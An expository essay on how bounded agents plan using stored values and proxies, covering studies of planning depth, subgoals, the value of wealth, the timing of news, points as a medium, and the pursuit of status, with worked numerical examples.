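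Psychologists have long disagreed about whether strong players search further or recognise good positions better. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the debate back to Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players in 1946 to think aloud. He found no difference between stronger and weaker players in this test, but the stronger ones were better at reconstructing positions from memory. In later experiments, hurrying players or making them count backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely more on search. The two skills may well be connected, because experienced players in the four-in-a-row study were better at remembering the patterns that the model uses to score positions. If they also recognise those patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in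 the same time and so search deeper.

### When to stop thinking

How far ahead it is worth looking depends on the problem. In the puzzles of *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, players trace a path on a phone screen to collect every gem in a grid without passing through the same point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time works in some grids, but in others it leads to a dead end, and players have to plan as many as eight gems ahead.

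On the resource-rational account, thinking has a cost in time and effort, and a bounded agent should stop when further thought is no longer worth that cost. Let Q(a) be the agent's present estimate of the value of an action, Q′(a) its estimate after one more piece of thinking, and *c* the cost of that thinking. The agent should continue if

E[maxₐ Q′(a)] − maxₐ Q(a) > c

The left-hand side is the expected improvement in the choice. Suppose a person values staying in their job at 5 and moving to another firm at 4. An evening's research has a one in four chance of raising the value of moving to 7, and a three in four chance of lowering it to 3. Without the research they stay, which is worth 5. With it they move in the first case and stay in the second, for an average of 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.5. The research improves the choice by 0.5, so it is worth doing if the evening is worth less than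 that to them. If the research could never raise the value of moving above 4.8, it would be worth nothing, because they would stay anyway. By the same rule, the person in Savage's example who bets on a digit of π may do best not to compute it.

An agent that applies this rule to one thought at a time can stop too early, because two facts may together change a choice that neither would change alone. In the full theory, thinking is itself a series of decisions, and the best way to think is the one with the highest expected utility after accounting for all the time and effort it takes. Finding it is usually harder than solving the original problem. Theorists use the theory as a standard for judging how people plan, and Kuperwajs and colleagues note that it doesn't specify the process people use.

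Stored values make such a rule easier to apply. In a later version of the plan-until-habit model, the agent uses them at the edge of its search to judge whether looking further along a branch could change its choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that this version reproduces the effect of time pressure on planning depth and the gradual shift from planning to habit as people gain experience with a task.

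Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of about 12.5 million online chess games, in which researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to calculate how much a deep search improved on a shallow one in each position. Players thought longer in positions where the improvement was greater, and this tendency was more pronounced in stronger players. But the engine's improvement is only a rough measure of what a person would gain from more thought, since the person may be unable to find the engine's move.

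Pruning is harder to reconcile with the account. A resource-rational agent would prune less when the best route led through the large loss, yet the volunteers who lost money by pruning did it as much as the others. A defender could reply that stopping at a large loss saves effort and usually works in everyday life, and that ninety minutes in a laboratory is too short to unlearn it. That may be true, but a theorist could defend almost any mistake as rational in some other setting, so the defender needs independent evidence about which routes people meet in everyday life.

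### Choosing a subgoal

People can also reduce the amount of planning they do by first aiming for a point partway to the goal. With three options at each step, a ten-step journey has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. A person who first picks a halfway point has to search only two sets of 243 five-step routes, or 486 in all. But the best route may not go through that point.

*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) defines the best set of subgoals as

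Z* = argmax_Z E[V_Z(s, g)]

where V_Z(s, g) is the value that a person achieves in going from start *s* to goal *g* when they plan through the subgoals in Z. The average is over all the journeys they might need to make. A downtown train station is a good subgoal because many good routes pass through it, whereas a friend's house across town is useful only for visiting that friend. The best set also depends on how the person searches. In one network, subgoals don't help someone who explores all the nearby places before more distant ones, so the model uses none.

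In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) analysed 11,117 planning tasks of this kind and tested 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks, a more varied set than any earlier experiment had used. They found that their theory justifies several existing rules of thumb for choosing subgoals, and that its predictions differ from those of two rival theories. On this view, a person keeps a subgoal such as the station in mind because it is useful for many different journeys. A person whose journeys change, for instance after moving house, may need different subgoals.

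### Do people give proxies the right weight?

A stored value or a subgoal helps only if the person gives it roughly the right weight. Decision analysts call an indirect measure of something a person ultimately wants a proxy attribute. Its correct weight follows from what the person believes and wants. Suppose a council believes that answering emergency calls a minute faster would save an average of 0.2 lives a year, and it would pay £2 million to save a life. Saving that minute is then worth £400,000 a year to the council. If the council says it would pay £600,000 a year, it gives response time one and a half times the weight that its own beliefs and aims imply.

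In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) begin with the argument by decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa that assigning utilities to proxies is a complex task. They consider three shortcuts: the best guess, relative importance and worst case heuristics. Shortcuts like these could lead the council to value the minute too little or too much. If it relied on its best guess, it might reason that a faster service will most likely save nobody in a given year, and value the minute at nothing. If it judged by importance, it might give response times nearly as much weight as survival, despite their modest effect on it. If it considered only the worst case, it might value the minute as though every call were a cardiac arrest.

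The six-box experiment measured an example of overweighting. One box was valuable because the next move from it could win 140 pence. Getting there lost volunteers 20 pence, and with at least two moves left they went 90 percent of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer win the 140 pence, so going to the box only lost them 20 pence, while the other move would have won them 20. They still went to the box about 40 percent of the time, ending up 40 pence worse off than if they had made the other move. To predict these choices, Huys and colleagues had to assume that people are drawn to states that have led to winnings on average, even when too few moves remain for them to do so again.

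The four-in-a-row study measured more broadly how well people weigh proxies. The researchers used their model to infer how each player scored patterns, then compared those scores with the true values of positions. The correlation was about 0.53 in the first laboratory session and fell slightly over the next four, so the laboratory players became stronger without getting better at weighing the patterns. Among users of the mobile version, the correlation started lower, at 0.48, and rose as they played. Van Opheusden and colleagues suspect that better weights matter more in chess and Go, where players need long experience or teaching to discover which features are useful.

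### From games to careers

These experiments don't show that people make career decisions in the same way, although researchers often mention such decisions as an example of planning. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers behind the four-in-a-row study, said in a university release carried by Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with real life. Three years later, Kuperwajs and colleagues still list as an open question whether results from constrained laboratory tasks hold in less constrained settings. They add that nobody yet has a theory of the process people use to plan, even in chess.

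Careers differ from the laboratory tasks in how people could learn the stored values. The students in the experiment with pictures faced the same first choice in at least 350 trials, which gave them plenty of experience for building a habitual value. Few people get more than a handful of promotions, so they can hardly learn what a promotion is worth this way. Keramati and colleagues suggest other ways to estimate what lies beyond the search, such as taking advice or imagining how things might go. These seem more plausible for a career, but their experiment didn't test them. The laboratory tasks also show people every available move, whereas someone thinking about a career has to come up with the options before comparing them. None of these models explains how people come up with options.

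## How well does wealth stand in for what it can buy?

People get far more practice with money than with promotions. Money is also easy to count, and it trades against most other things at known prices. It is therefore an obvious candidate for a stored value. Economists treat the utility of wealth as the utility of the best use its owner can make of it. For someone who will spend everything at once, that is

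V(W) = max u(x), where x is anything that costs no more than W

The shape of V therefore depends partly on what is for sale. Suppose a van costs £1,000 and would give its owner a utility of 10, while small comforts give 0.2 per £100. Someone who has £900 and can't borrow has wealth worth 1.8. If they bet £100 on a coin toss, they end up with either the van, worth 10, or £800, worth 1.6. The average is 5.8, so the bet is sensible even for someone who doesn't enjoy gambling.

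Most people spend their money over many years and earn more along the way. Let *c* be what a person spends this year, R what each pound saved will have grown to by next year, and *y* next year's income, which may be uncertain. The value of having wealth W in year *t* is then

V_t(W) = max_c { u(c) + γ · E[V_{t+1}(R·(W − c) + y)] }

where E stands for the average over possible incomes. This is the Bellman equation again, with the utility of this year's spending as the reward and next year's wealth as the next state. In the last year of life, a person with no heirs should spend everything, so V is simply u(W), and the earlier values follow by working backwards.

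A simple case has an exact solution. Suppose spending *c* thousand pounds in a year brings a utility of √c, and the person has *n* years to live, with no income, interest or discounting. The best plan is to spend the same amount every year, which gives

V(W) = n · √(W/n) = √(nW)

With £100,000 and four years left, the person spends £25,000 a year and gets a utility of 5 from each year, so the wealth is worth 20 units of utility.

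A bounded agent can use this result to decide on any small purchase without planning the four years in detail. It only needs to know how much V falls when it loses £1,000. At £100,000, V falls by about 0.1, so a £2,000 holiday means giving up about 0.2 of utility from other spending, and is worth taking if it would bring 0.3. At £25,000, V falls by about 0.2 for each £1,000, so the same holiday means giving up about 0.4 and isn't worth taking.

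### The same sum in different hands

The formula also shows that a sum of money has no fixed value. If prices double, the £100,000 is worth only 14.1. If the person is healthy enough to live nine years instead of four, it is worth 30. Better things to buy or better ways to save would also raise its value, so a full value function would need all of these as inputs along with W.

The value of wealth also depends on how well the person spends it. The formula assumes perfect planning, just as V* in the Bellman equation assumes perfect choices. Someone who spends half of what remains in each of the first three years, and the rest in the fourth, gets 19.1 instead of 20. Someone who spends £90,000 in the first year and divides the rest evenly gets 15.0, which a perfect planner could get from £56,000.

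For the same reason, comparing rich and poor people can mislead us about what money does for either. Suppose a healthy person has £100,000 and nine years to live, while a sick person has £25,000 and four years. The healthy person's wealth is worth 30 and the sick person's is worth 10. Another £75,000 would raise the value of the sick person's wealth only to 20, because half of the gap comes from health. Part of the benefit of a high income may also come from having more than other people, which a general rise in incomes wouldn't provide. Someone deciding whether to take a better-paid job needs to know what the extra money would do for them, given their own health and habits.

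### When the news comes after the choice

In the recursive equation, the person learns next year's income before deciding how to spend it. Sometimes people have to commit themselves earlier. They sign a lease or have a child before they know how much money they will have. Suppose a person must choose between a modest plan and an expensive one, with these utilities:

| | If poor | If rich |
|---|---|---|
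| Modest plan | 6 | 7 |
| Expensive plan | 2 | 12 |

The person has an even chance of being rich. If they find out before choosing a plan, they take the modest plan when poor and the expensive one when rich, for an average of 9. If they find out afterwards, they must choose one plan for both outcomes. The modest plan averages 6.5 and the expensive one 7, so the gamble is worth only 7, even though the odds and prizes are the same.

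More generally, let *p* be the chance of being rich. With early news, the gamble is worth 6 + 6*p*, the average of the stored values 6 and 12 weighted by their probabilities. With late news, it is worth the larger of 6 + *p* and 2 + 10*p*. The person switches to the expensive plan when *p* passes 4/9, and the value then rises more steeply with *p*. Averaging any fixed pair of stored values for "poor" and "rich" gives a single straight line, so no pair can match the late-news value for every *p*.

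Early news can never make such a person worse off, provided they can simply ignore it. If *a* is a plan and *w* a level of wealth, then

maxₐ Σ P(w) · u(a, w) ≤ Σ P(w) · maxₐ u(a, w)

On the left, the person picks a single plan to use at every level of wealth, and on the right, they pick the best plan for each level. The two sides are equal when one plan is best at every level that could occur.

### A broken axiom

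Besides lowering the value of a gamble, the bend can lead to choices that violate the independence axiom, on which expected utility theory rests. Under this axiom, if I prefer one prize to another, I should also prefer a half chance of the first to a half chance of the second, when I get the same thing otherwise. The plan example can break this rule, but only if we add a third level of wealth. With only "poor" and "rich", a higher chance of being rich is always at least as good, so no inconsistency appears.

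Let "comfortable" be a level in between, worth 6 with the modest plan and 8 with the expensive one. The modest plan includes nothing that a little extra money would improve. The four gambles below then have these values:

| Gamble | News before the choice | News after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable for certain | 8 | 8 |
| Half chance of rich, otherwise poor | 9 | 7 |
| Half chance of comfortable, otherwise poor | 7 | 6 |
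| Quarter chance of rich, otherwise poor | 7.5 | 6.25 |

The last two gambles are the first two, each mixed with an equal chance of being poor. When the news comes late, the person prefers certain comfort to the half chance of riches, 8 against 7, but the preference reverses for the mixed gambles, 6 against 6.25. This breaks the independence axiom, even though the person maximises expected utility at every step. The preference reverses because they choose the expensive plan for the first two gambles and the modest plan for the last two, and comfort is worth much more with one plan than with the other.

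When the news comes early, the order stays the same, 9 over 8 and 7.5 over 7, because the person is averaging fixed values for the three levels of wealth. If an agent used those fixed values when the news came late, it would value the even gamble at 9 and choose it over certain comfort, getting 7 instead of 8.

*The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (Spence and Zeckhauser, 1972) examines how a delay in resolving lotteries affects the choice between them. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) summarizes earlier work showing that if a person has to make consumption decisions while waiting for a lottery to resolve, the lottery's utility is not the usual expected utility.

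Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern induced preferences*, asked how far a more flexible theory could cover these cases. In their theory, the value of a gamble may depend on when the news comes, but gambles that resolve on the same date must still obey the independence axiom. The theory therefore allows for the difference between 9 and 7 in the plan example, but not for the reversal, where all the gambles resolve late. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a person's ranking of wealth gambles to fit the theory, and considered how well it approximates the ranking when those conditions fail.

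*Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) treats a preference for early news as if the person took some unseen action between one piece of news and the next. In the plan example, that action is the choice of plan. The paper's survey of special cases implies that Kreps and Porteus's model requires the action to leave the person's ranking of later gambles unchanged, but the choice of plan changes that ranking. With the modest plan, comfort is worth no more than poverty, while with the expensive plan its value is 60 percent of the way from poverty to riches. If comfort were worth 6.6 with the modest plan, it would be 60 percent of the way with both plans, and the reversal would disappear. *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) allows somewhat more general preferences. In Ergin and Sarver's classification,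 Machina's version drops the requirement, so it allows for the reversal.

I don't think any of this counts against expected utility as a standard. The person's utilities for plans and outcomes obey the theory throughout. The problem comes from giving each level of wealth a single value that ignores the plan. An agent that stores a value for each pair of wealth level and plan, such as "rich with the expensive plan", can go back to using ordinary averages. But it needs more memory and has to notice which commitments matter.

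### What early news is worth

People lose less from late news when they can adjust their spending gradually. Ergin and Sarver describe a person who may get a promotion with a large pay rise several years from now. If they knew today that they would get it, they could save less or borrow more and start enjoying the money. If they spend more without knowing, they risk ending up in debt.

A simplified version with two years and the √c utility shows roughly how much the person loses without early news. They have £100,000 now and will get either £300,000 or nothing next year, with equal chances. With early news, they spend £200,000 in each year if the money is coming and £50,000 if it isn't, for an average utility of 21.2. Without early news, their best choice is to spend about £70,000 this year, which gives an average of 20.2. The loss is about 5 percent, compared with 22 percent for the person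 choosing between two rigid plans.

The £70,000 is also well below the £125,000 the person would spend this year if they were certain to receive £150,000, the average of the two amounts. The difference is precautionary saving. Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Treich (2003) note in *Optimal consumption and the timing of the resolution of uncertainty* that people save in this way when their marginal utility is convex, meaning that the value of an extra pound falls quickly at first and then more slowly as they spend more.

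Early news can also save thought. In another of Ergin and Sarver's examples, a student must rank two schools without yet knowing which suits her better, but her ranking will matter only if another student leaves both places open to her. Suppose the better school is worth 1 and the other 0, finding out which is better takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2, and the chance that she will have a choice is one half. If she investigates before knowing whether she has a choice, she gains 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.05 on average. If she waits until she knows, she makes the effort only when it is useful and gains 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 on average. Similarly, someone who knows they won't be rich can skip comparing large houses.

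People might also want early news because they dislike suspense. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, distinguish a purely psychological preference about when to learn of future consumption from the value of learning about income early enough to plan. An experiment with money prizes could easily confuse the two, since winners can adjust their spending. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) therefore used lotteries over consumption itself, which in their experiment meant work on a task and time watching YouTube. Even an experiment without money may not fully separate the two. Ergin and Sarver point out that a person who can neither save nor borrow might still act on the news in ways an economist doesn't observe, for instance by buying durable goods that suit a richer or poorer future, or by preparing mentally for it.

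### Working for points

So far the agent has known what its money can buy and valued the money accordingly, which real people don't always do. In *Medium maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between a six-minute task that earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and the vanilla, which is generally the more popular flavour.

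A separate group chose between the same tasks, but earned 60 points for the shorter one and 100 for the longer one. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla ice cream, or 100 for the pistachio. More than half chose the longer task and exchanged their points for pistachio. Many more students worked longer for the less popular flavour with points than without them, although the work and the ice cream were the same. Three other studies in the paper found similar effects.

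Every total from 50 to 99 points is worth a gallon of vanilla, and 100 points are worth a gallon of pistachio, so for a student who prefers vanilla, 100 points are worth less than 99. The students had all the information and needed only one step of lookahead to see this, so limited computing power can hardly be the whole explanation. Hsee and colleagues describe an "illusion of advantage", in which the larger number makes the worse option look better. In terms of stored values, students may have applied a rule that more points are better, which is true in most settings where people collect points.

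Another possible explanation is that students with no firm preference took the 100-point ice cream to be the better one, as people often take a high price as a sign of quality. That would be a reasonable use of the points, though less so for anyone who already knew both flavours.

In this research, a medium is something with no value in itself that people can trade for an outcome they want. *Medium maximization* reports that a medium can also create an illusion of certainty or linearity. For example, a guaranteed 100 points may seem like a safe reward even if the points can only be traded for a raffle ticket. Points that accumulate at a steady rate can hide the fact that further effort brings less and less of what the person wants.

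The illusion of linearity could be expensive where money is concerned. Take the person with four years to live again, but suppose that they must first earn their money, at a cost in effort of 0.1 for each £1,000. Earning W thousand pounds then leaves them with

2√W − 0.1W

The person's net gain in utility is highest when they earn £100,000, where the money adds 20 and the effort takes away 10, leaving them 10 better off. If they earn £400,000 instead, the money adds 40 and the effort takes away 40, so they are no better off than if they had not worked, even if they spend every pound perfectly. If they die with some of it unspent, they end up worse off than if they had not worked.

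A person could make this mistake by relying on a value they learned when they were poorer. At £25,000, another £1,000 is worth 0.2, twice the value of what they give up to earn it. Someone who keeps using that figure will think the work is worthwhile however much they already have. The figure was correct when they learned it, and working longer hours won't show them that it has changed. To find that out, they would have to pay attention to what the latest £1,000 added to their life.

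The ice-cream experiment doesn't show how many people earn too much in this way. Its points had one use and the students had to decide within minutes, whereas money keeps for decades and buys nearly everything for sale. A person who works longer than they need to for what they want now could be making the students' mistake or preparing for wants they don't have yet.

### Saving for unknown wants

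People have a serious reason to treat money as a target when they don't yet know what they will want to buy. Suppose a person will eventually want a boat, a workshop or a spare bedroom, each equally likely, and can afford only one. The right purchase is worth 9 and either of the others nothing. If they buy now, they have a one in three chance of being right, so the purchase is worth 3 on average. If they keep the money until they know, higher prices and lost time reduce the value of the right purchase to 7, which is still better than buying now. Buying the boat now would be better only if they were at least 78 percent sure they would want it.

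This follows from the same inequality as the value of early news, with wants in place of levels of wealth. Early news lets someone learn how rich they will be before committing to a plan, so they don't have to accept one plan for every case. Holding money likewise lets them learn what they want before choosing. This defence of wealth as a stand-in also suits a bounded agent, which can work towards a sum of money without first predicting its tastes in twenty years.

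The defence covers only wants that money can meet later. Suppose a parent could work overtime and earn the 7 from the last example, or spend those evenings with their young children, which is worth 4. Let *q* be the chance that what the parent will later want most is something money can't buy by then. The overtime is then worth 7 × (1 − *q*), so the parent should go home if *q* is above about 43 percent. People who judge by money alone will leave *q* out, because wants that money can't meet have no price.

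The person must also spend the money eventually, unless they want it for its own sake or mean to leave it to someone. Waiting helps only while there is time to use what they learn. In the √(nW) example, £100,000 is worth 20 with four years left and 10 with one year left. If the person spends that last year still saving it for some future want, it is worth nothing to them.

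## What does status predict, and what is lost when everyone pursues it?

Some of the things people want most aren't for sale, such as a particular spouse or a group's attention. Other people decide who gets them, and often favour those they think highly of. Status is a person's rank in the esteem of others. *The Significance of Status* (Markus and Ridgeway, 2022) cites the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished status from wealth and power, although it often goes with them. A village priest, for example, may have high status but little money.

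von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, distinguish dominance, the ability to inflict costs on others, from prestige, the ability to confer benefits on them. People give way to a bully out of fear, and to a good doctor because they value her help. Strictly speaking, only the doctor has their esteem, but researchers usually count both as status because both receive deference. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, point to growing evidence that the two are separate. On the conflict models that *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes, however, rank depends only on the threat of harm, whatever others think of a person's value. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a large man may frighten his rivals and also be a welcome ally.

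People can't observe esteem directly, so they judge it by signs. In 1991, a group of economists suggested as examples a Harvard degree, a title, good table manners, a Ferrari and, in the inner city, a pair of Air Jordans and a large boom box. These signs vary greatly by place and period, and some people acquire them without gaining the esteem.

### Why someone with ordinary aims seeks rank

In *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, the economists Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1991) tried to explain why people care about status without assuming that they want it for its own sake. The people in their model have ordinary wants, but some are for things that no market sells, such as the most attractive mate, a good place at the dinner table, or the cemetery plot with the best view. Many people want the same ones, so a society needs some way to allocate them, and Cole and colleagues treat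 status as the ranking that determines who gets them.

Rank then has what they call an "indirect utility". If *k* is a person's rank and *g* is a set of goods that people of that rank may receive, its value is

V(k) = Σ P(g | k) · u(g)

The value of rank is a stored value, like that of the promotion. Someone who uses it will work for rank much as if they wanted rank for its own sake.

The main example is marriage. Each father divides his wealth between his own spending and his son's inheritance. The women differ in a quality that every man values, which is spread evenly among them from 0 to 1, and each accepts the richest man who proposes. The richest son therefore marries the woman at 1 and the poorest son the woman at 0.

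Suppose every father has £100,000. With amounts in thousands, he gets a utility of √c from spending *c* himself, √b from leaving his son *b*, and the quality of his son's wife on top. If marriage didn't depend on wealth, he would leave half. When it does, the fathers end up like this:

| Son's rank | Inheritance | Utility from money | Wife's quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | £50,000 | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 |
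| Middle | £75,000 | 13.64 | 0.5 | 14.14 |
| Top | £84,000 | 13.14 | 1 | 14.14 |

The totals are equal because the fathers start with the same wealth and can copy one another, so none can stay better off than the rest. The father at the bottom has no reason to save more than he would without the competition, and the others save until they are no better off than he is. If a lottery had paired the couples, every father would have left £50,000 and the average total would have been 14.64. The competition uses up everything the fathers could have gained from their sons' marriages, but the wives benefit because they share the larger inheritances.

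In the full model, which covers many generations, nearly every family saves more than it would without the competition, but no family changes its rank. People also tend to save more when wealth is fairly equal, because a slightly larger inheritance then moves a son ahead of more rivals.

Cole and colleagues compare this society with one in which a son inherits his father's rank, as long as the father married at his own level. Extra saving can't improve the son's match there, so families save no more than they would for other reasons. People in both societies want the same things, but wealth is worth more in the one where it brings rank. The inherited ranking lasts only under some distributions of wealth, because a rich man of low rank may tempt a woman to break the marriage rule, and people near the bottom have little status to lose by breaking it.

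The model assumes that all men agree about which women are most desirable, and that all women agree about which men are. Real tastes vary, which should weaken the competition. The model shows only that ordinary wants are enough to make people pursue rank.

### Does status bring children?

It is hard to measure how much status helps people get what they want, because people want different things, but counting their children is easier. Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine have had less influence on family size. The studies measured status by physical size or strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by outcomes such as number of wives, births and surviving children.

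Status weakly predicted men's reproductive success, with an overall correlation of 0.19 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.31). If both follow bell curves, then of two men picked at random, the one with higher status has greater reproductive success about 56 percent of the time.

For males of other primate species the figure was 0.80, with an interval reaching 1.19. The interval can pass 1, the limit for an ordinary correlation, because von Rueden and Jaeggi used a transformed scale, on which 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. By the same calculation, the higher-ranking of two males would have greater mating success about 73 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between humans and other primates, because the primate figure covers only mating success, while the human one also includes outcomes such as child mortality, which had a weaker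 link with status.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi also tested whether status matters less among foragers, who tend to share food and make decisions by consensus. They found no significant difference. The figure was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tend garden plots, 0.18 for farmers and 0.29 for herders, though the herders' figure came from only 15 results. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which covers 90 human populations, likewise found that reproductive inequality hardly varied with how people got their food. It suggests that norms favouring monogamy limit this inequality. If so, the value of rank depends on marriage rules in real societies too.

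These correlations don't isolate the effect of esteem. Of the four measures, only political influence comes close to status itself. A skilled hunter may raise more children because he brings home more meat, even if nobody admires him for it. In that case, status doesn't screen off hunting skill, which would still help predict how many children he raises once his status is known.

Research among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon suggests how status might help. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, both dominant and prestigious men have more children within marriage and more affairs, and both receive support from allies and deference from competitors. Only prestigious men lose fewer children and marry women who start having children earlier. High-status men don't receive more food than their peers, which counts against extra food as the explanation. *UCSB Anthropologists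 Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility* reports that a younger wife and the ability to recruit allies were the most important links between status and surviving children. Wealth isn't always necessary. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among BaYaka foragers, a man's popularity in gift games predicted whether he had several wives.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that richer men in industrial societies have only modestly more children than poorer men, largely because poorer men are more likely to have none. This weak link with reproduction doesn't make status a poor guide to what people want, since few would name the number of their descendants as their main aim. People in these societies may still seek status for the friends or interesting work it brings.

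### Paying for applause

If people valued status only for what it brings, they shouldn't give up money for recognition that brings nothing else. *Status as a Valued Resource* (Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, 2004) tested this in five national cultures. An earlier version of the paper gives the details of the test with students at the University of Pennsylvania.

The students played in groups of four, with 30 cards each. Each student chose how many cards to send to the experimenter, who mixed the cards the group sent and drew one. Its owner won the first stage and was the only one who could play for money. The experimenter then added blank cards to the winner's remaining cards to make 30 and drew again. If the card wasn't blank, the winner received $20. Sending more cards therefore raised a student's chance of winning the first stage but lowered the chance of then winning the $20.

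Forty-four students played this version. Another 36 heard beforehand that the experimenter would publicly announce the first-stage winner and encourage the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. The average number of cards sent was 16.09 in the first group and 17.72 in the second, a difference that is only just statistically significant. If all four players send the average number, each can expect $2.32 without the applause and $2.05 with it, so the applause costs each player about 27 cents.

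The whole increase came from the men, who went from 16.68 cards to 19.70, while the women stayed at about 15.3. Huberman and colleagues call this difference between men and women preliminary. In the five-culture study, people in every culture gave up some money for status. The tendency was stronger in cultures with a high "power distance", an index of how far people accept unequal power.

They conclude that people value status independently of money. The students went their separate ways afterwards, so the applause could hardly help them later. But students who were told that everyone would congratulate the winner may have thought winning the first stage was the point of the game. A student who had learned that recognition brings benefits might also pursue it out of habit, as the students in the ice-cream experiment pursued points. The experiment shows that people will pay for recognition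 even when it brings them nothing else, but it doesn't show whether they want it for its own sake or are using a stored value where it doesn't apply.

Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of one another, would have sent about 13 cards each. Even the students who expected no applause sent more. Huberman and colleagues suggest that winning a round brings some status even without applause, but the students may also have misjudged the odds.

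### Two rivals and one prize

When several people pursue rank, they can lose utility even if each of them values rank correctly, unlike the agents in earlier sections, who lost utility because they valued an intermediate state wrongly.

Suppose two colleagues compete for a post worth 10. Each can choose low effort, which subtracts nothing from their payoff, or high effort, which subtracts 3. If one works harder, that person gets the post. If they make the same effort, they share the prize or toss a coin for it, which is worth 5 to each.

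| | Rival makes low effort | Rival makes high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 5 | 0 |
| High effort | 7 | 2 |

The table shows one colleague's payoff. High effort is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so both work hard and each gets 2. If neither had worked hard, each would have got 5. A better estimate of the post's value wouldn't help, because 10 is already correct. If this is a mistake, it is a collective one, because one person's effort changes who is ahead, but equal effort by both cancels out.

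Economists call a good positional when its value to a person depends on how they compare with others. *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024) adopts the economist Fred Hirsch's observation that growth makes competition for positional goods more important. As people become richer, demand for attractive jobs, city property and leisure land rises, but supply doesn't keep up. A person who ignored relative position would do badly in that competition, so it is reasonable for each person to care about it.

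The waste is greatest when high effort costs slightly less than 5, because both colleagues still choose it and their combined costs nearly equal the prize. If it cost more than 5, neither would choose it. A fee of 2.5 on high effort would therefore help both by raising its cost to 5.5. Both would then make a low effort, and each would get 5 without paying the fee.

Rivals who compete repeatedly may keep their effort low without a fee. Suppose each keeps effort low until the other works hard, and then works hard from then on. A rival who works hard first gets 7 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 5 in every round. With a discount factor of at least 0.4, keeping effort low is at least as good. This arrangement is much harder to sustain with hundreds of rivals, or when nobody can see how hard the others are working.

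Hard work may also benefit other people. Suppose the colleagues are scientists, and each one's extra effort produces findings worth 4 to everyone else. The total is then 12 when both work hard and 10 when neither does, so society gains from the competition even though the two rivals are worse off.

Rivals who value being ahead for its own sake can end up worse off even when there is no scarce prize. Tyssedal illustrates this with two hunters. If they hunt a stag together, each gets 10. Either can catch a hare alone and get 4, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunters who care only about food do best by joining a partner who hunts the stag. But if they care first about being ahead and only then about food, each would rather have 4 when the other has 0 than have 10 when the other also has 10, so both hunt hares and get 4. Tyssedal admits that putting position first in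 every case is a strong assumption. He adds that pairs who cooperate over time will move ahead of those who don't, so a concern for position can also strengthen the case for cooperation.

### More than one ranking

A common reply is that people don't all compete in the same ranking. Someone can be the best chess player in town, the most trusted nurse on a ward or the leading expert on local mosses. Each ranking is still zero-sum, because one person can move up only if someone else moves down. But if people care most about the rankings in which they do well, adding rankings can raise the total satisfaction people get from status.

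Suppose two people each value first place in the town's only club at 10. One of them gets it, so the total value is 10. Now suppose the town has a chess club and a gardening club. The first person values leading the chess club at 10 and the gardening club at 2, and the second person values them the other way round. If each leads the club they prefer, the total value is 20. Neither would give up 3 to compete for first place in the other club, which is worth only 2 to them.

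Having more rankings lets more people enjoy being admired. It does less for the goods in Cole and colleagues' model, because a new club doesn't create another seat at the head of the table or another cemetery plot with the best view. More rankings help with such goods only if members of different clubs want different ones. How much people lose by competing therefore depends partly on whether they want esteem itself or what it brings.

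### How do people come to want status?

Eli Tyre argues in an online essay, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, that evolution directed people at status itself. He says that people in every culture learn what counts as high status there, although the signs vary enormously, and then pursue it with their full ability to plan, sometimes over decades and in careers that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. On his view, people learn the concept of status as they grow up, but evolution somehow built the brain so that they are motivated by it. Tyre raised the point in a debate about whether designers could direct an AI system at an abstract goal.

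He contrasts status with curiosity. A curious person does whatever is interesting but seldom plans how to be as curious as possible, whereas some people do make plans that look like attempts to maximize their status.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain produces social motives, replies that people don't need a general concept of status to pursue it. Suppose Bob wants to sit with the popular children at lunch, and at dinner he dreams of being a film star. An observer would say that he wants status both times, but on Byrnes's account, Bob imagines each future separately, and an innate system deep in the brain marks each as desirable. Bob doesn't have to connect the two. Similarly, a person could plan to eat meat and plan to eat vegetables without a general concept of eating.

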